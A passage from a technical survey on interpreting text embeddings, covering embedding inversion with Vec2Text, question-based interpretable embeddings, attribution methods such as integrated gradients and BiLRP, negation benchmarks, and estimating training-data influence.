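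The strongest version of Vec2Text keeps several candidate texts at each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to *e*. The table gives results for GTR-base, an open embedder, and for OpenAI's ada-002.

| Embedder | Average length in tokens | Correction rounds | Recovered exactly | Average cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0 | 0% | 0.91 |
| GTR-base | 32 | 1 | 0% | 0.96 |
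| GTR-base | 32 | 50 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| GTR-base | 32 | 50, several candidates | 92.0% | 0.99 |
| ada-002 | 32 | 50, several candidates | 60.9% | 0.99 |
| ada-002 | 81 | 50, several candidates | 8.0% | 0.99 |

The attack also works on newer commercial embedders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Apart from capitals and surrounding spaces, it exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions from the OpenAI embeddings, 31.6% from Mistral's and 14.8% from GTR-base's. For general instructions, the figures were 24.5%, 18.5% and 11.1%. These rates aren't comparable with the 92% above, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds and one candidate. They caution that another attack might rank the three embedders differently.

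### What the decoder adds

A recovered text is strong evidence about what an embedding contains, but the decoder is a language model and can also produce likely words that the embedding doesn't encode. Many of the health instructions probably begin with a stock phrase such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder can complete from rough information about the topic. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that this repetition may have raised the scores.

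Names are harder to guess, because a decoder might learn which names are common but not which one appears in a given text. Morris and colleagues used Vec2Text to invert the embeddings of 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with invented names. It recovered 89% of the full names, so this information must have come from the embeddings.

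Embedding the reconstruction again is a useful check, but it can't confirm every word. For the longer texts in the table, the average cosine was 0.99 although only 8% of the reconstructions were exact. A wrong text can therefore have nearly the same embedding as the right one, and a decoder that finds such a text will fill in the remaining details from language patterns it learned in training.

Even an exact reconstruction doesn't show where a property lies in the vector. If Vec2Text recovers the word "not", the embedding must distinguish the sentence from its opposite. But the decoder reads all the coordinates through a nonlinear network, so there may be no direction for negation. Recovering the word also doesn't show that it has much effect on the embedder's similarity scores. When Morris and colleagues added random noise to GTR-base embeddings, one noise level lowered the average search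 score by only 2%, while the reconstruction score, which measures overlapping word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. Recovering the exact wording seems to depend on small differences between vectors that hardly affect search, although a decoder trained on noisy vectors might recover more of the wording.

A decoder can also describe a vector without trying to recover the original text. *SemCSE-Multi* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) does this for papers on invasive species. A language model wrote short summaries of 37,786 abstracts, each covering one aspect, such as the species, the ecosystem or the hypothesis. Brinner and Zarrieß trained an embedder to produce a separate 150-dimensional vector for each aspect. A small network then converts each vector into inputs for Llama 3 8B, which writes a sentence about that aspect.

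They used perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, to measure how much the decoder relied on the embedding. For summaries of the species, it was 5.0 with the right embedding, 13.9 with another abstract's embedding and 37.9 with none. On a logarithmic scale, using the wrong embedding instead of none gives about half the improvement that the right one gives. That half must come from learning what such summaries generally look like, while the other half depends on having the right embedding. So the decoder uses the embedding, but a fluent sentence about a species doesn't by itself show that the embedding specified it. The language model also sometimes wrote things in the summaries that the abstract didn't support.

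### Editing a vector and decoding the result

Decoding can test whether a direction represents what we think it does, as well as describe a text's embedding. If *d* is supposed to represent formality, we can add a step α*d* to a text's embedding *e* and decode the result. The new text should be more formal but otherwise have the same meaning.

Suppose an embedder gives "We can't come" the vector (0.8, −0.6) and "We are unable to attend" the vector (0.8, 0.6). Moving the first vector by 1.2 along the direction (0, 1) produces the second, so the direction seems to represent formality. If the text nearest to the moved vector had been "The ministry declined to comment", the direction would have mixed formality with government. A list of projections onto the direction might not have revealed this.

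The test needs several controls. Decoding the unedited vector shows which changes come from the decoder alone, and steps of the same length in random directions show how much any edit changes the text. Larger steps should have larger effects. The decoded text also has to be embedded again, and the result should lie close to *e* + α*d*. If no text comes close, the edit has produced a vector outside the range of real text embeddings, though the decoder may still have written something plausible. A success would show that texts in that part of the space differ in formality as the direction predicts, but not that a search engine or classifier relies on the difference.

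In a similar test, Brinner and Zarrieß placed a new abstract on a two-dimensional map of the other papers, noted its position and removed it. From the position alone, they computed an embedding that would land there and decoded it. For species, the perplexity of the abstract's real summaries rose only from 5.0 to 5.9, far below the 13.9 for a mismatched embedding. The decoder can therefore handle vectors that no text in the collection produced, as editing requires. But the test only covers points where a real abstract would fit, and a long step along a direction may reach points where none would.

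### Questions as dimensions

A designer can avoid decoding by naming each dimension in advance. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, have a language model answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it mentions time. Each answer becomes a 1 or a 0 in the embedding.

These question-based embeddings were mainly used in neuroscience. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a brain scanner, and a linear model predicted their brain activity from answers to questions about the preceding ten words. GPT-4 wrote 674 candidate questions. For one participant, 29 of them were enough to beat an older interpretable model with 985 features, so the whole model fits on one page. The questions did much worse than BM25, a word-matching method, in web search. With 2,000 questions, the average of 1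 divided by the rank of the right document was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, looked for questions that distinguish texts better. They grouped 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters with UAE-Large, an ordinary embedder. For each cluster, they gave GPT-4o-mini six texts from inside it and 36 from outside, and had it write questions whose answer should be "yes" only for the six. For example, "Does it live in water?" is too broad a question for whales and dolphins because it also fits sharks, whereas a question about echolocation excludes sharks. After they removed weak questions and near-duplicates, 9,614 remained.

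Sun and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million web passages would cost about $245,000. They cut this to $41 by training one small classifier per question to predict GPT-4o-mini's answer from the text's UAE-Large embedding. Each entry of the new embedding is therefore the output of a classifier applied to an ordinary dense vector.

A reader now has to read hundreds of questions instead of thousands of dense coordinates. Two sentences from the standard similarity tests share 449 "yes" answers on average. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the list by splitting the clusters repeatedly and writing questions at four levels, from general to specific. A second model links each specific question to the more general one it most strongly implies. The embedding keeps the answers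 to the specific questions, but the explanation shows the general questions, each of which may stand for several specific ones.

### One pair, entry by entry

In one example, Oda and colleagues compare the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" with a passage explaining that 90/60 is normal for many people and that dizziness or fainting is a reason to see a doctor. The table lists the six entries they show.

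| Question | Query | Passage | General question shown to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it likely to be used in academic settings or coursework? | yes | yes | Is it concerned with improving understanding or skills? |
| Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process? | yes | yes | the same |
| Is it presented in a clinical or educational context? | yes | yes | Does it discuss physical or anatomical concepts? |
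| Is it related to health or medical conditions? | yes | yes | the same |
| Does it mention accepted blood pressure thresholds? | no | yes | none |
| Is there an absence of alarming or unsafe conditions? | yes | no | none |

For vectors of ones and zeros, cosine similarity is the number of shared ones divided by √(*ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of ones in the two vectors. If these six entries were the whole embedding, each text would have five ones, four of them shared, and the cosine would be 4/5 = 0.8. Each shared "yes" would contribute exactly 0.2. The shared ones account for the whole score, whereas an SAE's shared features can leave out part of a retriever's score.

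The answers are less convincing than the arithmetic. The two answers that differ make sense, since only the passage gives a threshold and warns of fainting. Of the shared answers, the one about health is clearly right, but neither text looks like coursework, and the query asks for an explanation without giving one. These doubtful answers still raise the similarity. The general wording of the questions also makes the best reason for the match harder to see, because "related to health" becomes "physical or anatomical concepts".

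### The cost in accuracy

The table compares question-based embeddings with ordinary ones on a scale where higher is better. The search column averages six datasets.

| Method | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 62.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 80.0 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
| UAE-Large | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| BM25 | not reported | not reported | 43.2 |
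| Questions written as in Benara and colleagues | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Sun and colleagues, rebuilt in 2026 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Oda and colleagues, most specific level | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Oda and colleagues, one level up | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |

The fairest comparison is with UAE-Large, because the classifiers in the last three rows start from its embeddings. Converting those embeddings into answers lowers the score by about 7 points on sentence similarity and 4 on clustering, but cuts the search score nearly in half, to well below BM25's. Search often depends on a particular name or number, which a general list of questions is unlikely to cover. Oda and colleagues took the ordinary embedders' scores from the 2024 study, so the gap to today's best embedders is probably wider. The hierarchy improves readability and hardly affects accuracy.

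### Blocks for negation and quantity

In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) named only part of the embedding without losing accuracy. Their model, S3BERT, assigns 15 blocks of 16 entries in a 384-dimensional sentence embedding to aspects such as negation, quantity and who did what to whom. The remaining 144 entries are unnamed.

The training targets come from meaning graphs, which represent a sentence's events, participants and negations as linked nodes. A program converted 1.5 million pairs of similar sentences into graphs and scored how well each pair agreed on each aspect. If *M*ₖ is the graphs' agreement on aspect *k*, and *F*ₖ and *F*ₖ′ are the two sentences' blocks for it, training minimises the average over all aspects of

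[*M*ₖ − βₖ cos(*F*ₖ, *F*ₖ′)]²,

where βₖ is a learned scaling factor. A second term penalises any change in the overall similarity score from that of the original embedder. Without it, the correlation with human ratings on a standard test fell to 0.52. With it, the correlation was 0.84, slightly above the original's 0.83.

The next table gives the rank correlation of graph agreement with a block's cosine and with the original embedder's overall cosine on 2,500 new pairs.

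| Aspect | Original embedding | S3BERT block |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Named entities | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| Coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Negation | −0.02 | 0.33 |

Comparing blocks can show a specific way in which two sentences differ. "The man likes cheese" and "the man doesn't like cheese" had a moderately high overall similarity, but their negation blocks had a cosine of −0.30. For "two cats are looking at a window" and "a white cat looking out of a window", the quantity blocks had a cosine of −0.15, which may explain why people rated the pair as less similar than the embedder did.

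It is less clear that S3BERT's named blocks determine the score. On the standard test, ranking the pairs by the similarity of the 144 unnamed entries alone gives almost the same order as the full score (rank correlation 0.993). The negation block may still matter for pairs that differ only in a "not", but for most pairs the named blocks seem to describe the comparison in readable terms without being needed to produce the score.

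### Do the dimensions measure what their names say?

The evidence for all of these designs is partial. Sun and colleagues' classifiers reproduce 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on new texts, but a high figure is easy to reach because most answers are "no". When a classifier answers "yes", GPT-4o-mini agrees only 74% of the time. This figure is more relevant because explanations list the "yes" answers. It could be lower on ordinary text, since half of the texts sampled for each question came from the cluster the question was written to fit.

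GPT-4o-mini can be wrong too. In the paper's case study, it labels a title about cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people as research on neurological conditions. Sun and colleagues present this as a correct distinction, although ordinary ageing isn't a neurological condition. Benara and colleagues checked several language models on 54 datasets with known answers and found fairly high average accuracy. But accuracy was near chance for the question "Is the input about math research?", because the models also classified other texts full of numbers and formulas as math research. An embedding entry with that name would really measure whether a text looks quantitative.

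The accuracy of a model built on the answers is also weak evidence that any particular answer is right. Benara and colleagues trained a single small network to imitate the language model's answers. Its answers differed from the language model's 11.5% of the time, yet predictions of brain activity based on them were almost as good, with an average correlation of 0.111 instead of 0.114.

Sun and colleagues and Oda and colleagues measure readability by the number of questions a reader must consider, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that their questions need a fuller evaluation by people. A direct test would have people answer a random sample of the questions marked "yes" without seeing the classifier's output. S3BERT's quantity block has the best support. Its negation block has a correlation of 0.33, which is too weak to rely on for a single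 pair, and the block's targets come from an automatic parser. Like Karwa and Singh's negation coordinate, the negation block needs a test on pairs that don't contain "not", such as "with sugar" and "without sugar", which people can label with certainty.

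## Tracing a projection or a similarity score to the words of the input

Named dimensions and decoded sentences describe a whole text without showing which words led to that description. Attribution divides a model's score into contributions from parts of the input, usually words or tokens. The score can be a text's projection onto a direction or its similarity to another text.

### The average of the token projections

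With mean pooling, part of the work seems to be done already. If *e* is the average of the token vectors *x*₁ … *x*ₙ and *u* is a direction, then

*e*·*u* = (*x*₁·*u* + … + *x*ₙ·*u*)/*n*.

The projection is exactly the average of the token projections. Many embedders then scale *e* to length 1. This divides every token's term by the same number, so each token keeps its share of the total. But the length depends on all the tokens, so replacing one word also changes the other tokens' terms.

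Tracing a projection to individual words is difficult because each token's vector also contains information from other words. Suppose the starting vectors in "the nurse smiled" have projections of 0, 6 and 0 onto a gender direction, and a single attention layer replaces each vector with half of itself plus a quarter of each of the other two.

| Token | Projection before the layer | Projection after it | Share of the final total |
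|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| nurse | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| smiled | 0 | 1.5 | 25% |

The average is 2 before and after the mixing. The formula assigns a quarter of the final projection to "smiled", although all of it came from "nurse". In this example we could undo the mixing because we know the weights. In a real model, the weights depend on the words and each layer also applies nonlinear functions, so tracing the projection back to the words requires a more elaborate method.

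### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced one such method, integrated gradients, in 2017. It compares the text with an uninformative baseline, usually a row of padding tokens, the blanks that programs use to fill up short texts. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline's starting vectors *r* to the text's starting vectors *x*, and measures along the way how sensitive the score *F* is to each entry. The contribution of entry *i* is

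(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ(*r* + α(*x* − *r*)) dα.

In practice, the program averages the slope over a few dozen or more points. A word's contribution is the sum of the entries in its vector, and the contributions of all the words add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*r*), a property called completeness.

Take a sentiment score *F* = *g* − 2*gn*, where *g* is 1 if "good" is present, *n* is 1 if "not" is present, and both are 0 for the baseline. "Good" scores 1 and "not good" scores −1. Along the path from the baseline to "not good", *g* and *n* both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The slope for "good" is 1 − 2α, which averages to 0, and the slope for "not" is −2α, which averages to −1. These averages are the words' contributions, so "not" accounts for the whole score of −1. Yet deleting "good" would raise the score from −1 to 0, so a word with a contribution of zero can still affect the score.

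The method also works for a similarity score if we hold one of the texts fixed, because the score is then a projection onto that text's embedding. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) did this for a small mean-pooled retriever, first with padding in place of the query and then with padding in place of the document. For a question about gold as a hedge against inflation, "invest", "gold" and "best" raised the score and "against" lowered it. Words that appeared in both texts tended to have high contributions. After further training on a collection of COVID papers, in which every document began with its title, the titles' total contribution changed from negative to positive. The training could plausibly have caused this change, but Yüksel examined only a few queries closely and had no independent way to check the contributions.

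One possible check is to blank out the words with the largest contributions and recompute the embedding. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) does this for an embedder that writes out reasoning before it embeds a query. The check replaces the input vectors of the top-ranked reasoning tokens with the padding vector and leaves everything else unchanged.

### Why similarity needs pairs of words

Two separate lists of contributions can't show which words matched. Suppose we compare "bad coffee" with "awful coffee" and each of the four words gets 0.5 in its own list. The same lists could result from a score of 1 made up of 0.4 each for bad–awful and coffee–coffee and 0.1 for each of the other two pairs, or from one made up of 0.25 for every pair.

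A similarity score multiplies two embeddings, so a word's contribution depends on the other text. "Bank" may raise a text's similarity to a document about loans and lower its similarity to one about rivers. Opitz and colleagues conclude that similarity models need second-order methods, which assign contributions to pairs of input parts. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) gives an example with a photo and its caption. Masking the parts chosen by a pairwise method pushed their similarity below average. A gradient method that scored parts one at a time left the word "restaurant" unmasked, which kept the similarity near average.

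Two methods for text embedders share the same plan. They first divide each coordinate of each embedding among the words of its text. Then, for every pair of words, they multiply the two words' contributions to the same coordinate and add up the products over all coordinates. Suppose "cheap flights" has the embedding (3, 1) and "low fares" has (2, 2), divided as follows:

| Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
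|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1 | 2 |
| flights | 2 | −1 |
| low | 1 | 2 |
| fares | 1 | 0 |

This gives a word-by-word matrix:

| | low | fares |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 5 | 1 |
| flights | 0 | 2 |

The four cells add up to 8, the dot product of the two embeddings. The row for "cheap" adds up to 6, which is what "cheap" would get if we held "low fares" fixed. The first step, dividing the coordinates, is the hard part, and the two methods do it differently.

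### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, divide the coordinates with integrated gradients:

1. For text *a*, take a reference *r*ₐ made of equally many padding tokens, and choose *N* evenly spaced points on the line from *r*ₐ to *a*.
2. At each point, compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each embedding coordinate changes with each input entry.
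3. Average the *N* tables to get the integrated Jacobian *J*ₐ, and do the same for text *b*.
4. Calculate *A*ᵢⱼ = (*a* − *r*ₐ)ᵢ (*J*ₐᵀ*J*_b)ᵢⱼ (*b* − *r*_b)ⱼ for every entry *i* of *a* and *j* of *b*.
5. Add up *A*ᵢⱼ over the entries of each pair of tokens.

The product *J*ₐ(*a* − *r*ₐ) is the total change in the embedding along the line, *e*(*a*) − *e*(*r*ₐ), so all the cells add up to [*e*(*a*) − *e*(*r*ₐ)]·[*e*(*b*) − *e*(*r*_b)]. This sum equals the similarity score only if the references have zero embeddings, and the embedding of padding normally isn't zero. The exact version of the method therefore subtracts the reference's embedding from every text's embedding, which changes the scores. If the padding had the embedding (1, 1) in the example above, the similarity of (3, 1) and (2, 2) would fall from 8 to 2.

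Möller and colleagues therefore retrain the embedder to work with the shifted embeddings and with dot products, since a zero vector has no cosine. Using cosines, their best ordinary model had a rank correlation of 0.876 with human similarity ratings, and the adjusted version reached 0.859, which they consider a small drop. But the matrix entries sum to the dot product, and with dot products the correlation was 0.826. A 2024 version of the method works on unmodified embedders but is only approximate. Opitz and colleagues report that it agrees sufficiently with the exact one.

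The guarantee also requires enough points on the line. For the best model, 50 points were enough to attribute scores to the vectors in the ninth layer with an average error of 0.005. The seventh layer needed 1,000 points, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to shrink at 2,500. A RoBERTa model could attribute scores down to the input words with an error of 0.01. The accurate matrices for the best model therefore start from vectors that already contain context, so they still have part of the problem with "the nurse smiled".

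These matrices can still be informative. In one, the model linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. But they are harder to summarise than they look. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. A heat map that highlights a few strong matches can therefore leave out much of what determined the score.

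### BiLRP

BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced, divides the coordinates by working backwards through the network. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted it to text. It starts with the value of one embedding coordinate and passes it down layer by layer. Every unit *k* shares out the relevance *R*ₖ it has received among the units below it, in proportion to what they contributed:

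*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*q*ⱼₖ / Σⱼ *q*ⱼₖ) *R*ₖ,

where *q*ⱼₖ is the contribution of unit *j* to unit *k*. A unit with a relevance of 6 that received 2 from one unit and 1 from another passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second.

BiLRP needs a special rule for attention, which treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. Relevance then follows the information that attention moves between tokens but ignores how the weights were computed, so a word that mainly changes the weights may get too little credit. The cells add up only approximately to the score, because the network contains constant offsets that belong to no word.

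Both methods need a separate backward pass through the network for every coordinate of each embedding. Two texts with 768 coordinates each need 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. An embedder with 4,096 coordinates would need 8,192. Integrated Jacobians also repeat these passes for each point on the line, though a computer can process many points at once. BiLRP's results for a text can be stored and reused when it is compared with other texts, but attribution is still practical only for selected pairs, not for every result of a search engine.

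Vasileiou and Eberle also tested BiLRP on a task where the correct explanation is known. They trained BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences have in common, so the correct matrix should highlight only identical nouns. BiLRP's matrices had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.67 for comparing BERT's token vectors directly and 0.62 for a simpler method based on second derivatives. This is good evidence that BiLRP can find the relevant pairs, at least where the rule is as simple as matching nouns.

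### Token alignment in ColBERT

Some search models avoid the problem of dividing an embedding because they never combine the token vectors. ColBERT, from 2020, keeps one vector per token. Each query token looks for the passage token with the highest dot product, and the score is the sum of these best matches:

score = Σₜ maxⱼ (*q*ₜ·*c*ⱼ),

where *q*ₜ is the vector of query token *t* and *c*ⱼ that of passage token *j*. An operator can draw a line from each query word to its match and write the exact contribution next to it, without any backward passes.

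The lines connect contextual vectors, though, which also carry information from surrounding words, so a line from "smiled" to "doctor" may reflect the nurse. The alignment still correctly shows how ColBERT adds up its score, but not how a model that computes its score another way reaches its result. In the noun-counting test, comparing token vectors mostly matched identical words of every kind, although the model had learned to count only nouns.

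### Shared nouns

Several studies of older embedders found that nouns weigh heavily. Möller and colleagues found that their best model focused on nouns and verbs. In Vasileiou and Eberle's analysis of Sentence-BERT, pairs of nouns contributed most to similarity across 1,379 sentence pairs. Some matches were superficial. In a multilingual BERT without similarity training, matching "two" with "three" raised the similarity score, as did matching "key" with the first half of "keyboard", which had been split in two.

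Adding up contributions by part of speech favours common parts of speech, so noun pairs could have the largest total partly because sentences contain many nouns. According to Opitz and colleagues, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) avoided this problem by building sentences with fixed structures and varying one part at a time. Sharing the nouns that name the participants raised similarity more than sharing the verb or the modifiers.

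It is unclear how far the finding about nouns applies to the embedders of 2026, which differ from Sentence-BERT in size, training data and often architecture. No comparable experiment on them seems to exist, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis to test on any newer model.

### Negation

More recently, the NevIR benchmark, by Weller and colleagues, tested how search models handle negation. It uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with two queries that each fit just one of the documents. A model passes if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Most of the models did no better than that. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and found some progress among embedders such as GritLM. But only models that read the query and document together did reasonably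 well on both NevIR and a second test, which has queries such as one for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Training embedders on one test didn't reliably help with the other.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two current embedders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a small Jina v5 model, which *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) ranks third and eighth among 36 models, including chatbots used in place of embedders. A language model reversed one claim in each of about 63,000 documents, for example changing "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated". The smallest edits changed less than 2% of the document. The table shows how often each retriever scored the original higher than the altered version.

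| Retriever | All edits | Smallest edits |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 68.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| Jina v5 small | 52.2% | 56.3% |

For both embedders, the median difference between the two scores was only 0.01. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that the embedders can't reliably distinguish a document from its negation. However, their queries are general topics that don't specify which version is wanted. Two documents that disagree about a blood count are equally relevant to a question about blood counts, so equal scores aren't necessarily a mistake. BM25 doesn't model negation either, and it scored the originals higher probably because the edits removed words that also occur in the query. The experiment does show that reversing a claim hardly changes the scores of current embedders. A test like NevIR is needed to determine whether they would rank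 the correct version higher when the query specifies one.

An embedding can contain information that has little effect on the similarity score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text side of a model that matches captions with images. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. The model thus has a fairly consistent direction for negation, but comparing captions with images by similarity makes poor use of it. If text embedders behave the same way, "not" could contribute a lot to a projection onto a negation direction and almost nothing to a search score.

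### Fine detail

A single vector for a passage can also miss details that a word search would find. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested this with 404 short queries and 3,024 image captions in Chinese, labelling how relevant each caption was to each query. Typical mistakes were captions about purple butterflies for the query "purple flower" and a caption about a cardboard box with a "do not step" symbol for "shoe".

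| Method | Search score |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 66.5 |
| BGE, 0.1 billion parameters | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.6 |
| GTE-Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 86.6 |
| BGE 0.1B, retrained on keywords and summaries of captions | 91.8 |
| People, on a tenth of the queries | 97.8 |

All the embedders beat BM25 overall. But on queries for a single object, person, place or concept, BM25 did better than the small BGE model 40% of the time and worse 28% of the time. The weakness applies to at least one leading embedder, since Qwen3-Embedding-8B was still near the top of the ranking in August 2026, though newer ones may have improved.

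The retrained model's score suggests that the vector has enough room for the details. A small model can keep them if its training rewards this. But the same retraining lowered its scores on product search (from 64.6 to 60.2) and video search (from 69.9 to 65.2). In a search for the Chinese edition of the second season of the show *Alone*, a version trained on keywords gave too much weight to the season and the language and too little to the show. An embedder has to weight the details before the query is known.

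### What attribution can't guarantee

Completeness constrains only the total of the contributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for classes of models as flexible as neural networks, methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring the model's behaviour. A method is linear if its contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its contributions for each. The theorem covers every such method, including integrated gradients.

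An input's contribution doesn't determine which way the score will move if we increase the input slightly. For example, the functions *F*(*x*) = *x* and *G*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² are both 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, any complete method therefore has to give the input a contribution of 1 in both cases. But if we increase *x* slightly from 1, *F* rises and *G* falls.

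The same limit applies to the exact version of integrated Jacobians. Each row of its matrix adds up to a word's integrated-gradients contribution with the other text held fixed, so the row totals are no better at predicting the effect of changing that word. BiLRP, which is only approximately complete, also comes with no guarantee about the effect of a change.

Words that nearly always occur together are also hard to rank by importance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that one largely determines the other. Which of two such features ranks first is a matter of chance. They recommend averaging contributions over several trained models. For a text embedder, this suggests caution about any claim that "Hong" mattered more than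 "Kong".

Opitz and colleagues accept that no method is certain to be faithful, and propose treating the methods as separate pieces of evidence instead of looking for one right explanation. In their example, ranking tests, pairwise attributions and controlled sentences all point to the same weakness with negation. This approach is reasonable, but the pieces of evidence have to be independent. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP both multiply coordinate-by-coordinate contributions, so they could agree because they share a flaw. Agreement between either of them and a ranking test like NevIR is stronger evidence.

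Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has defined a specific question, evaluating the model on many altered inputs can answer it better than more complex attribution methods. To find out whether "nurse" shifts a sentence's embedding toward the female end of a gender direction, one can replace it with "teacher", "surgeon" and "clerk" and compare the projections. Natural substitutes are safer than deletions or padding, which can produce inputs unlike anything the embedder was trained on. An attribution matrix is useful for choosing which substitutions to try first.

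## Tracing a direction in a contextual model to its training text

Brunet and colleagues could subtract a document's counts from GloVe's co-occurrence table to estimate how removing the document would change a gender score. Contextual models have no such table. Researchers can still estimate which training texts matter most and check the estimates by retraining, but they are much rougher.

### What the word-vector method relied on

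A contextual model adjusts its parameters a little after each batch of text, rather than fitting a finished table. Each adjustment depends on the parameters that earlier batches produced, so nobody can subtract one text's contribution afterwards.

Contextual models such as transformers also share their weights among all words, so a training passage about football can change how the model processes "nurse". In Brunet and colleagues' estimate, each word had its own vector and its own small block of *H*, the table of second derivatives. A transformer's *H* doesn't split by word, and for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 8 billion rows, so researchers approximate it, often by ignoring the entries that pair parameters from different layers.

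The influence formula also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. Brunet and colleagues met this condition by holding most of GloVe's parameters fixed, but a deep network's loss has many low points. Researchers commonly add a constant to the diagonal of the approximated *H* so that a computer can invert it, but the loss still doesn't meet the assumption.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured how well such estimates work in a small case. They trained the language model GPT-2 small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen passages in turn. Because removing one passage has a tiny effect, they repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in all. The average rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.40, which is too low to trust the estimate for any one passage. Brunet and colleagues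 found much higher correlations, but on an easier test that used groups of documents with extreme predicted effects, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### When the effect depends on the rest of the batch

Text embedders add another difficulty, because many of them learn by comparing the texts within a batch. Suppose a query has a similarity score of *s*₁ with its own passage and *s*₂ … *s*ₙ with the other passages in the batch. A typical contrastive loss for this query is

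−log [exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))].

Training pulls the query and its passage together with a strength of 1 minus the fraction in brackets. For example, a question about vaccines might score 3 with its own passage. The strength is 0.27 if the only other passage in the batch is about antibodies and scores 2, but 0.007 if that other passage is about football and scores −2. The same training pair therefore affects its own score about 40 times as much in the first batch as in the second.

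Deleting a training pair also removes one of the wrong answers that every other query in the batch was compared with. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) therefore estimates a pair's influence in two parts, as a correct match and as a wrong answer for the other queries. Differentiating the loss shows that the second part should depend on the wrong answer's share of the sum in the loss. The preprint inverts this fraction, which would give the most weight to the least similar wrong answers, so the formula is worth checking before use.

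The paper tests its method on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With a random 10% of the fine-tuning examples for a set of food photographs removed, retraining the model gave 84.93% accuracy, and adjusting it with the influence estimate instead gave 84.87%. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because removing examples hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy was 84.80% after retraining without the examples the method rated most valuable, and 84.83% after retraining without those it rated most harmful.

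*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) gives a more general method for losses that don't split into one term per example. One of its three test cases is learning to rank search results. Neither paper traces the directions of a text embedder, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so. The best evidence for contextual models comes from language models that generate text.

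### Co-occurrence counts and linear maps

Counting can still help, though counts no longer determine the vectors. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they looked for a matrix *W* and an offset *b* such that *Ws* + *b* approximates the model's final vector for the object (trumpet), where *s* is its vector for the subject (Miles Davis) at a middle layer. They computed *W* from eight examples by averaging how the final vector responds to small changes in *s*.

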